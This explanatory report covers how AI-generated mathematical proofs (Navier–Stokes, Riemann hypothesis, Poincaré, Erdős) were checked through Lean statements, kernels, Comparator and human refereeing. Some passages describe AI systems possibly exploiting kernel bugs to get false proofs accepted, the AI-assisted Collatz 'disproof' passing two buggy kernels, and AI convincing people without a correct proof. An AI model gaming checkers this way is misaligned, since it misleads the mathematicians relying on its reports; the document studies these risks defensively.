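Bastounis and colleagues found the same thing in a much more important proof. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", and Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check had given mathematicians confidence in the result. The formal theorems, which OpenAI describes in *NavierStokesAndEuler*, concern a fluid with an outside force acting on it. They state that for any positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which no smooth solution lasts forever. In unbounded space, the theorem covers only solutions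 whose energy stays bounded. The official wording of the Millennium Prize problem allows such a force, but the theorems do not settle whether a fluid can blow up without one. A reader who knew only the headline could easily miss this.

The mismatches that Bastounis and colleagues report are inside the proof. One concerns an estimate for a smooth function F and a second function, N⁻¹F, which solves an equation involving F. Write ‖F‖ₘ for the largest value that F or any of its derivatives up to order m can reach. The two versions are:

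| Version | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Written paper | ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄ |
| Lean code | ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅ |

C and K are constants that may depend on m but not on F. The Lean estimate is weaker because using it requires controlling five extra derivatives of F instead of four. Both proofs sum an infinite series, but the Lean proof bounds the terms in a way that requires one more derivative.

The other mismatch is in an argument that two solutions of the equations must be identical. The paper bounds a quantity involving pressure by the size of the difference between the two velocities, while the Lean bound also involves how steeply that difference varies in space. The Lean proof splits the integral differently and uses different inequalities, and neither bound obviously follows from the other.

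Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They asked GPT-6 Astra about each passage, and it described the discrepancy in just over three minutes. But they had told it which passage to examine and that they suspected a mistranslation, so the exercise does not show how many such mismatches the model would find unaided.

### A limit on faithful translation

In the same paper, Bastounis and colleagues prove a limit on what any translator can do. A textbook might define n as the smallest natural number for which a certain polynomial equation, with n as one of its coefficients, has no solution in natural numbers, and then make a simple remark about 1/(n + 1). A faithful translator has to determine whether n exists, because if it doesn't, the remark is meaningless and the translator should refuse to translate it. No program can determine this correctly for every such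 equation with nine or more unknowns.

The proof turns the question into one about computer programs. By a classical result, for every program there is a polynomial equation, with n as a parameter, that has a solution exactly when the program eventually stops on input n. So the equation has no solution for some n exactly when the program runs forever on some input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can always solve the halting problem, the question of whether a program stops on one given input. Deciding whether a program runs forever on some input is harder, and even a machine that could solve the halting problem would fail. By allowing more elaborate definitions, Bastounis and colleagues obtain questions at every higher level of a standard scale of difficulty, and they conclude that faithful autoformalization is "harder than any computational problem".

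This conclusion applies to a translator that must be right about every possible text, a standard human mathematicians cannot meet either. When they are unsure whether n exists, they ask the author to prove it, and an AI translator could likewise make the existence of n a separate statement that needs its own proof. The theorem rules out an automatic filter that catches every silent default value, which is a good reason to read the definitions. But it doesn't show how often mistranslations occur in ordinary papers, for which the Navier–Stokes and Meta cases are better evidence.

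### Why the theorem can hold even if the prose is wrong

If the formal statement is faithful and Lean accepts a proof of it, the theorem is true, even if the written proof contains errors. Bastounis and colleagues concede this but object to treating the Lean proof as confirmation of the written one. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) have little doubt that the Navier–Stokes solution is correct, though they find most of the written proof incomprehensible. They also report that many of the written and formal versions in the October release differ, some significantly.

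The divergence matters to people who want something other than the final theorem. Suppose an analyst wants to use the estimate from the Navier–Stokes paper. The Lean code supports the version with five extra derivatives, so if five are enough for her, she should cite that version. If she needs the version with four, she has to check the paper's argument herself. A reader who wants to learn the method has a similar problem, because Lean may have checked a different method from the one in the paper.

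Experts can use Lean on the written argument itself, but this requires many more comparisons. *FaithSieve* (2026) presents a system that breaks a written proof into small steps and formalises each one separately. The system counts Lean's acceptance as strong evidence only if the formal version matches the written step, so a person or program must judge this match at every step instead of once for the whole theorem. An AI could also write new prose from the Lean proof, but Bastounis and colleagues note that a reader would then have to check that translation too.

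### The four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture

On 4 December 2026, OpenAI released six manuscripts and a Lean proof that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false. The conjecture is that every smooth four-dimensional space with the same basic shape as the four-dimensional sphere can be matched to it by a map that is smooth in both directions. A single "exotic" sphere, which matches the ordinary one continuously but not smoothly, is enough to refute it.

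*OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not run Lean or Comparator when it added the files to its public collection. Someone else had run Lean by the next day, and *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (GeekRadar, 2026) describes a public build report in which Lean accepted the proof, with only its standard axioms and no missing steps.

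The formal statement in OpenAI's claimed disproof of the smooth 4D Poincaré conjecture is unusually easy to check. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) found that OpenAI had adapted the statement from Mathlib's own version of the conjecture and negated it. Go Check Yourself had not yet run the proof as of 5 December, and its audit lists many of the definitions in the 327,902 lines of code as unread. But the statement itself uses standard Mathlib concepts, so a reader needs those other definitions only to follow the proof.

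Mathematicians usually state the conjecture for compact spaces, roughly those that do not extend to infinity, but the Lean version does not mention compactness. Omitting a condition makes a refutation easier because it allows more possible counterexamples. If a non-compact space could qualify, the Lean proof might have refuted a different and less interesting conjecture. A standard theorem of topology rules this out. It concerns the fourth homology group, an algebraic object that depends only on a space's basic shape. This group is non-zero for the four-dimensional sphere, but it is always zero for a connected four-dimensional space that is not compact. Every space that meets the other conditions is therefore compact.

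The difference between the written proofs and the code is much larger. The lead manuscript distinguishes exotic spheres from the ordinary one using Khovanov homology, a tool from knot theory. The Lean proof is instead based on counting solutions to the monopole equations. GeekRadar reports that, according to OpenAI's release note, the formal theorem also leaves out several of the manuscripts' other results, including the claim that there are infinitely many exotic spheres.

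Kim Morrison, a Lean developer and former research mathematician, helped define the "lasagna modules" that the Khovanov argument depends on. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) joked that this approach might be "nonsense" without a Lean proof, and started a public project to write one. For now, a topologist who cites the existence of an exotic four-dimensional sphere can rely on the Lean proof, but one who needs infinitely many such spheres has only the manuscripts.

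## Checking a formal proof and the software that accepts it

Once a reader is satisfied with the formal statement, the remaining evidence for the theorem comes from software. That software can accept a bad proof if the proof's code leaves a gap that Lean allows, if the code changes what the statement means, or if Lean's kernel has a bug. In the summer of 2026, researchers found several bugs in the kernel, just as AI systems were beginning to write proofs too long for anyone to check another way.

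### How a kernel checks a proof

Lean's logic is a form of type theory, in which every expression has a type. The number 7, for example, has the type "natural number". A mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q.

Suppose h is a proof of "P implies Q" and p is a proof of P. Then h p, which means h applied to p, is a proof of Q. To check this, the kernel looks up the type of h, confirms that p has the type that h requires, and assigns h p the type Q. If p proved some other statement, the kernel would reject the expression. The kernel can also confirm that 2 + 2 = 4 by calculating both sides. A long proof is a huge collection of such expressions, each of which may refer to earlier ones.

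Authors rarely write these expressions themselves. They write commands called tactics, such as an instruction to simplify a formula or argue by induction, and Lean runs a program that turns each command into an expression. The Lean reference manual explains that a bug in a tactic does not threaten the system's soundness, the guarantee that it accepts only what follows from its axioms. If a faulty tactic produces a faulty expression, the kernel rejects it.

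The expression is therefore a certificate, like Cole's factors. A correct kernel produces the same result whether a professor, a beginner or an AI model wrote the expression.

A proof's source affects how many precautions a reader should take. Lean's guide to validating proofs distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. A Lean file can run its own code while Lean compiles it, and an AI system that keeps trying until Lean accepts its work might find a bug before it finds a proof. Treating these proofs as malicious is so far a precaution. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, wrote in December in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that he had not seen any AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to.

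### Does the code compile?

The second of Buzzard's four questions, after whether the statement is right, is whether the project compiles. To compile a project, Lean reads every file, runs the tactics and sends the resulting expressions to the kernel. An error means at least one step failed.

Compiling a formal proof can take a lot of computing power. On 4 September 2026 Anthropic announced its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which an internal model had produced in 11 days. The company had asked Buzzard to look at the code beforehand. He put it in a sandbox, which limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer, because unknown code could in theory delete his files. His machine soon ran out of memory. He recalls on Xena that he told Anthropic he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500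 gigabytes of memory. The Xena Project's *FLT* (2026) reports that the 13.4 million lines then compiled, taking nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib.

The check added little to confidence in the theorem, because Buzzard was already 99.9 per cent sure that the existing proof was right. He found that the code followed the early literature on that proof. The code covers prime exponents from 17 upwards, and an earlier Lean proof by four mathematicians covers the smaller odd primes. Buzzard learned much more about what AI can now formalise. By comparison, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years.

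A project can also compile without errors because Lean never opened the file with the main theorem. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore tells authors to check that the build includes that file.

### Does the code prove the stated theorem?

Lean code can compile even when part of a proof is missing. An author can write "sorry" in place of the missing proof, and Lean gives a warning instead of an error. Mathematicians use this placeholder to sketch an argument and fill in the details later. An author can also declare a new axiom, which the kernel accepts without proof.

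A single Lean command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those it inherits from other theorems, and any placeholder shows up in the list. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms:

- *Propositional extensionality* makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- *Choice* lets a proof pick a member of any collection that is not empty.
- *Quotient soundness* makes related objects equal when a proof groups them together, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction.

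Anything else on the list needs an explanation. Rute would not rule out an axiom that stands for an important earlier result too hard to formalise, but thinks each such axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

The list of axioms exposed a fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a few lines of code that earned the blue check marks Lean's editor shows beside a finished theorem. The security company had found a function whose mathematical definition and compiled version gave different answers to the same question. This is a contradiction, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. To use the compiled answer, however, the proof had to rely on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Lean recorded this as a fourth axiom, which anyone could have seen by printing the list.

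Reading the theorem and its axioms on screen is still not enough if the code may be malicious. A file could define its own version of "prime", or change Lean's notation, so that a familiar sentence means something else. Comparator, the tool that checks a submitted solution file against a trusted challenge file, can rule this out. Lean's *Comparator* documentation gives the procedure:

1. Comparator compiles each file in a sandbox.
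2. It exports the results as plain data, with no code that could run.
3. It confirms that the theorem and every definition its statement uses are the same in both exports.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
5. It sends the solution's expressions to Lean's kernel, and to other kernels if the user asks.

The guarantee holds only if the user has not compiled the solution beforehand, because the solution's code could have altered the challenge file. The sandbox and the kernel must also work. If the user adds a second kernel, only one of the two has to be correct.

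Comparator is also not enough on its own when a challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. Its documentation gives the example of a challenge to supply a statement A and prove that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when A is true. The organiser wants A to be simply "true" or "false", which would settle the hypothesis. But a solver could define A as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. Comparator would accept this, so someone has to read the solver's definitions.

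### Does the proof exploit a kernel bug?

Until 2026 people had found very few soundness bugs in Lean's kernel. Then AI models became good at finding them. On 22 July the developers fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes for Lean (2026), a malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only by running in the same process as the kernel, so Comparator was not affected.

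Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. Collatz conjectured that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The disproof contained no placeholders, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

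A week later, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained what had happened in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Lean's kernel failed to check one part of one kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part, but it was missing an unrelated check elsewhere. The disproof used an expression that Lean's kernel never inspected and the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers had a fix within an hour. Nanoda's bug had been public for at least a week by then, and the current version no longer had it.

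Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. If it had, passing both kernels was much weaker evidence for a proof than the kernels' separate records suggest. Those records come from bad proofs that arrived more or less at random, whereas a model with information about both bugs can search for a bad proof that passes both kernels. For the same reason, Lean's good record with human authors may understate the risk from a system that tries millions of variations.

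The episode also revived an argument about whether second kernels are worth having. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, compares using a second kernel to towing a spare car that turns out to be broken too. He would rather make the kernel smaller. Isabelle builds features such as recursive definitions out of a few basic axioms, so a mistake in one of these features cannot produce a contradiction, whereas Lean puts many of them in the kernel.

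De Moura draws the opposite lesson about second kernels, since the disproof needed bugs in both programs and a current version of nanoda would have rejected it. Better evidence for his view came from the bug hunt that followed. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched Lean's kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found several more programming mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. According to Lean's release notes, some of the kernel bugs fixed that summer could also have fooled Comparator if its user had not turned on an external checker. Paulson's remark was about errors in real use, but a deliberate search is the right comparison for a reader worried about an AI that looks for bugs. Paulson's case for smaller kernels still stands, and Lean's developers have since begun to simplify theirs.

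A second kernel helps most if its author did not copy the original. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean follows the official kernel closely, and it had the same bug that the Collatz disproof exploited.

### Kernels with a proof of their own

*Lean4Lean* (2024), which introduced Carneiro's checker, names three ways to make a proof assistant more reliable: test it, rewrite it independently, or prove it correct. Tests are least useful against soundness bugs, which tend to occur in situations the developer never thought of. A proof covers every situation, but verifying lean4lean has taken years, and in August 2026 the work did not yet cover the kind of definition where the bug was.

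Looking for a quicker route, Breitner asked Claude on 30 July to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it went. It eventually handled a large part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use, so he abandoned it. His next attempt led to con-leche, a kernel written in Lean with a proof that covers the whole program. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision, and that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

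The proof shows that con-leche is consistent, which here means that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. Each type corresponds to a set, and each expression to a member of the set for its type. If con-leche accepts a proof of a statement, the statement's set must have a member. The set for a contradiction is empty, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of one.

The proof covers con-leche as written in Lean, but a computer runs a compiled version, so a bug in Lean's compiler could still lead to a wrong verdict. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron, and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows the same method. A compiler bug would now have to affect both languages in the same way to make both programs give a wrong verdict.

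Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof, so there is some circularity in using con-leche to guard against that kernel's bugs. A reader who trusts nothing the official kernel accepts gains nothing from the proof. But for the guarantee to fail in this way, the consistency proof would have to exploit a bug in the official kernel that hid a mistake in con-leche, and a supposed proof of a false theorem would then have to exploit that mistake. The consistency proof is also a single document that other people can study and check with other kernels, while con-leche may go on to check millions of theorems.

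Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that no consistent system as strong as Lean's can prove its own consistency, so some assumption is unavoidable. The con-leche proof assumes that the set theory behind its model is consistent. Hales cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner that connects a close relative of Lean's logic to ordinary set theory with some extra axioms about very large infinite sets. Few mathematicians would worry about these assumptions.

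Even after several kernels have accepted a proof, a reader still relies on the following:

| What could be wrong | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|
| The formal statement and its definitions | Experts who read them |
| The set theory behind the logic | Long use without a known contradiction |
| The compiler that turns a kernel into a working program | Kernels in different programming languages |
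| The tools that export the proof and compare the statements | A second comparison tool, and matching exports from several people |
| The sandbox, operating system and hardware | Runs on other machines |
| The people who report the results | Public files and instructions for repeating the checks |

Size may become the biggest practical problem. De Moura mentions one project with more than 50 million lines of Lean and proposals for libraries of over a billion lines, and he acknowledges that the current way of running external kernels will not work at that scale.

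### The checks on the Riemann hypothesis proof

Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude released on 20 November 2026 required all these tools, because it came with no paper to referee. Alpöge posted a four-page note and an archive of Lean code. According to the volunteers' count in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), the archive contains 175,187 files, with about 17 million lines, no comments, and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas.

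The formal statement was the easy part, because the main theorem uses a definition already in Mathlib that experts had vetted. Four other theorems accompany it, including a version for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe how primes are spread among sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on. People often call this version the generalised Riemann hypothesis, but the name can also mean a much broader claim that the code does not prove.

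Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran most of the early checks within hours. The times below are in Coordinated Universal Time and come from his *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). The later entries come from Maier and from *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). Rubinstein ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo.

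| Date | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November, 16:43 | Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| 20 November, about 18:17 | Lean's kernel on every compiled file | Accepted |
| 20 November, 19:05 | Nanoda on the full export | Accepted after 28 minutes |
| 20 November, 21:19 | Con-leche on the full export | Accepted after 3 minutes |
| 20 November, 21:19 | Con-leche's comparison with the challenge file | All five theorems matched |
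| 20 November, about 21:55 | Lean4lean on every compiled file | Accepted |
| 21 November | Rubinstein's compilation, axiom list, kernel check and nanoda run | All passed |
| By the morning of 22 November | New build in a sandbox without network access | Same export as before |
| 26 November | Comparator with six kernels on a shorter proof | Accepted |

The five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out the trick behind the fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. That trick would have worked in the version of Lean that Alpöge used. Some of his code skips the checks that Lean normally makes before it sends an expression to the kernel. Lean allows this, but it leaves the kernel as the only safeguard. The Collatz disproof had also skipped those checks, which would have caught its error, so independent kernels were especially useful here.

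Five files exceeded lean4lean's default step limit but passed when Sutherland raised it. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean returned no verdict on the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. Sutherland did not count this as a rejection, and a newer version of con-leche accepted the proof.

On 21 November, the day after the release, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through Buzzard's four questions in order:

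- Experts had already vetted the statement.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export.
- Comparator and con-leche had both confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement.
- Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

The kernels worked on the exported data, so any malicious code in the original files could not have interfered with them.

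Judging by Maier's account, the last answer seems slightly premature. On the morning of 22 November, Lean's default kernel had still not produced a result on the full export. Neither had its "paranoid" version, which has extra protection against memory errors, nor the kernel stage of the main Comparator run. Buzzard had said he was waiting for Comparator. By then Lean's kernel had accepted every compiled file in both Sutherland's and Rubinstein's checks, but Comparator's developers avoid loading compiled files because an attacker could tamper with them. Lean's kernel had therefore not yet confirmed the export, the safer form of the proof, which nanoda and con-leche had already accepted.

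One Comparator run had finished by that morning. Volunteers had combined Alpöge's new proof with an existing formal proof to prove Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Comparator accepted the result.

Rubinstein, whose record continues to 26 November, reports no verdict from the unfinished runs on the original code. Those runs mattered less after 25 November, when Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. The next day, Comparator confirmed the statements and all six kernels accepted the proof after a five-hour run. Rubinstein's computers did not allow the sandbox, but Sutherland ran Comparator in a sandbox and got the same verdict. A theorem needs only one valid proof, so a number theorist who wants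 to use the Riemann hypothesis can rely on the shorter version.

The two proofs use different versions of Mathlib, so the same words could mean slightly different things in each. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* reports that Sutherland found the top-level definitions unchanged but some lower-level ones altered, and that he had not formally checked that the versions were equivalent. The site's 32 test theorems about the statements passed in both versions.

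The six kernels also provide fewer than six independent checks. The default and paranoid kernels are variants of one program, and lean4lean follows that program closely. Con-ron is a translation of con-leche. Nanoda is separate from all of these, so there are roughly three separate designs.

Claude is also a common factor, since it helped to find the proof and wrote con-leche, and both Sutherland and Rubinstein used Anthropic's Claude Code to run their checks. A sceptic might worry that an error or deception spread from one stage to the next. Nanoda and the official kernel are the best answer, since both existed before the proof and neither came from Claude. Anyone who still has doubts can download Sutherland's export and run a kernel on it. Con-leche takes less than four minutes to check it on a 64-thread machine with about 50 gigabytes of memory.

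## Having human referees read the argument

Many AI results have no Lean proof, and others have one that covers only part of the paper. Confidence in whatever Lean has not checked depends on people who read the argument. A referee is an expert whom a journal asks to do this before it decides whether to publish.

A referee's approval means that someone competent read the paper to some depth, found no fatal error, and thought the result new and important enough for the journal. It rarely means that anyone checked every line. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) collects evidence on this from mathematicians and people who study them. Editors of leading journals told the researcher Christian Greiffenhagen that they first ask for quick opinions on a paper's importance. The slow check for correctness comes later, and they do not regard it as a guarantee. The American Mathematical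 Society's ethical guidelines make the author primarily responsible for correctness.

Close refereeing can find deep errors. Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, and questions from one of the referees, Nick Katz, exposed a gap that took Wiles and Richard Taylor a year to repair.

Referees can also reject a paper without finding any error. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, submitted a long proof that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The reviewer declined to look for a mistake, because proofs of this claim almost always contain a hidden one, and suggested that Fukui formalise the argument in Lean. When he did, he found a step that he had never proved. The reviewer was right to expect a mistake, but based that expectation only on the base rate of errors in such proofs. A rejection like this should therefore not lower the confidence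 of a reader who already knows that rate.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that equal spheres cannot be packed more densely than the way grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, gave it to a panel of 12 referees led by Gábor Fejes Tóth.

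The panel worked for about four years and held a long seminar on the proof. Fejes Tóth reported that the referees were 99 per cent certain it was right, but could not check all the computations. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals*, told Hales that the referees would never be able to certify it because they had "run out of energy". The journal published the main paper in 2005.

According to MacPherson, the figure of 99 per cent came from spot checks. The referees had tested many separate claims, some of which took weeks to check, and every one was correct. Spot checks can show that errors are rare, but a single fatal error ruins a proof. Suppose referees check 300 steps of a 10,000-step proof at random and find no errors. If 1 per cent of the steps were wrong, they would have had only a 5 per cent chance of finding none. But if 0.1 per cent were wrong, the proof would contain ten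 errors, and the referees would have had a 74 per cent chance of missing them all. The panel's confidence therefore had to depend partly on its judgement that it had tested the steps most likely to fail.

In 2003 Hales started a project to write a formal proof, which he and his collaborators completed in August 2014. Hales and five colleagues had published corrections to the original text in 2010, and the formal proof followed a reorganised version of the argument. It confirmed the theorem, so the panel's confidence was well placed, but one success can't show whether referees who say "99 per cent" are right 99 times in 100.

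### Experiments with planted errors

The best-known experiments that give reviewers papers with known errors come from medicine. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. They randomly varied whether reviewers saw the authors' names and whether they had to sign their reports. The 221 who replied noticed an average of two weaknesses. Nobody noticed more than five, and 16 per cent noticed none. Neither hiding the names nor asking for signatures significantly changed how many they found.

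In *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues describe a larger trial with 607 of the journal's reviewers. They used three papers, each with nine major errors and five minor ones. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of the reviewers after the first paper had only a small effect.

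The average reviewer in these experiments found between a quarter and a third of the serious problems. Extra reviewers help, but perhaps less than one might expect, because they may all miss the same errors. If each reviewer independently has a 25 per cent chance of noticing any given error, three reviewers will find 58 per cent of the errors. Suppose instead that each reviewer has a 50 per cent chance of noticing any error in one half, and no chance of noticing those in the other half. The average reviewer still finds 25 per cent, but three reviewers find only 44 per cent, and no number of reviewers will find more than half.

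These figures do not apply directly to mathematics. A medical reviewer sees only a summary of what the researchers did, and many of the planted weaknesses were flaws of design or reporting that might not overturn the conclusion. A mathematical referee sees the whole argument, often has months to read it, and can reject it for one fatal error. But that error can be hard to find, because it may be a single wrong sign in a hundred pages.

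Mathematicians also disagree about much simpler arguments. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues, 2013), 109 research mathematicians judged a supposed proof in undergraduate calculus. They disagreed substantially about whether it was valid, and most of those who accepted it did not change their minds after seeing an objection that other mathematicians had raised. Together with the medical results, this is a good reason not to assume that referees have a low false-pass rate, but we can't infer the rate from it.

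### Nine mathematicians and an Erdős conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that the number of pairs never exceeds n^(1 + e), where e shrinks to zero as n grows. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) reported in *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* that an internal model had found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for some fixed δ > 0.

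The company released the proof with a companion paper by nine mathematicians. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a shorter version of the argument, which works as follows:

1. The points of Erdős's grid correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. The proof replaces these with larger number systems, in which each number corresponds to a list of f complex coordinates.
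2. It finds a large set U of numbers whose coordinates all have absolute value 1. Adding a member of U to any number therefore moves each of its coordinates by exactly distance 1.
3. It takes all the points of a lattice that lie within a certain region. Many of the moves from step 2 lead from one point in the region to another.
4. It keeps only one coordinate of each point, which gives a set of points in the plane with many pairs at distance 1.
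5. It lets f grow. The size of U and the number of points both grow exponentially with f, and U grows fast enough to provide the extra power δ.

The nine mathematicians did not all check the same things. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew the theory behind the number systems, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct. Timothy Gowers wrote that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail, and instead discussed what the result suggested about AI. OpenAI solicited the companion paper, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*.

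The best evidence that the group understood the proof is that they simplified it. The model had used many prime numbers to build its set U. Will Sawin saw that one was enough, and the full argument now takes only a few pages. Someone following a proof line by line can miss a gap more easily than someone rebuilding the proof from simpler parts. Melanie Matchett Wood also pointed out something a Lean check could not, that the AI's paper did not properly credit closely related earlier work. The companion paper discusses some of that work.

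Conditions were unusually good for this check. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thought people might have been less willing to examine the details if the final argument had been a bit longer. Wood warned that the success did not show how often AI had claimed a proof and been wrong. She expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to produce a correct one.

A formal proof followed quickly, but it was incomplete at first. In Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), Kevin Buzzard recalls that the company Logical Intelligence told him on 26 May that it had formalised the paper. The company's code assumed a deep result in number theory whose proof takes more than 100 pages. *Beyond the Library* (2026) identifies two established theorems that the code takes as given. On 26 June Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a Lean proof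 with no such assumptions. So for five weeks, readers relying on the disproof had to trust either human referees or a Lean proof that depended on published number theory. That theory was decades old and widely used, so the risk was small.

### The audit of "Ten Advances"

The mathematicians who checked the Erdős disproof had one short argument to check. In August 2026 OpenAI published a ten-chapter volume on problems in fields as far apart as sphere packing and quantum information. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 reports on these chapters, at least one for each. The project asked reviewers to state what they had checked, how certain they were, whether AI had helped them and whether they had any conflicts of interest.

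The audit sorts possible problems into four groups. A confirmed error requires a false statement, an invalid step or a counterexample. An unresolved gap is a necessary step without enough justification. An expository omission is a missing calculation that readers can supply without changing the result. Verification is incomplete when the reviewer did not check a passage closely enough to judge it.

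Sienicki and Sienicki found no confirmed serious error in any of the main results, but the depth of checking varied, as these five chapters show:

| Chapter | Subject | Reports | What remained open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sphere-packing bounds | 2 | Reviewers did not rederive every estimate |
| 4 | Connes's rigidity conjecture | 1 | Nobody wrote a second report |
| 6 | Repeated quantum games | 1 | Nothing, after the reviewers withdrew an objection |
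| 7 | Hardness of a lattice problem | 2 | Some calculations were very brief |
| 8 | Ehrhart's volume conjecture | 2 | Reviewers could not fully check several steps |

Neither reviewer of Chapter 8 found an error, but one asked for minor revisions and the other for major ones, because several passages were too compressed to verify. Sienicki and Sienicki classed the chapter as incompletely verified instead of averaging the two opinions. OpenAI had also published a Lean proof of each chapter's main result, so this doubt mainly concerns the written argument.

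The reviewers withdrew an objection to a lemma in Chapter 6 after they looked at the typeset page. A condition in the lemma used the average probability of failure, written as a symbol with a bar over it. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The reviewers reasonably objected to the altered formula, which may well have been false. Several reviewers could easily share this kind of false alarm if they all worked from the same extracted text.

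The audit is useful evidence, but its 18 reports are not 18 independent checks, because the organisers wrote some of the material, including the Chapter 6 audit, and used AI to help write and check their summary. The best outside support for Chapter 7 came from a later paper by Z. Song, who proved a stronger theorem. OpenAI had shown that a certain lattice problem is hard to approximate within a factor of n^(1/400), and Song raised the factor to almost n^(1/8). If Song's proof is right and uses the same assumptions, OpenAI's conclusion holds even if its own proof has a gap.

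### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

The single report on Chapter 4 matters more than most because someone later claimed the result was wrong. The available evidence from specialists is against that claim.

Mathematicians can build an algebra of operators, called the group von Neumann algebra, from any countable group. Different groups often produce the same algebra. In the early 1980s Alain Connes conjectured that this never happens for groups with two technical properties, infinite conjugacy classes and property (T). OpenAI's Chapter 4 describes an infinite family of different groups that have both properties and produce the same algebra.

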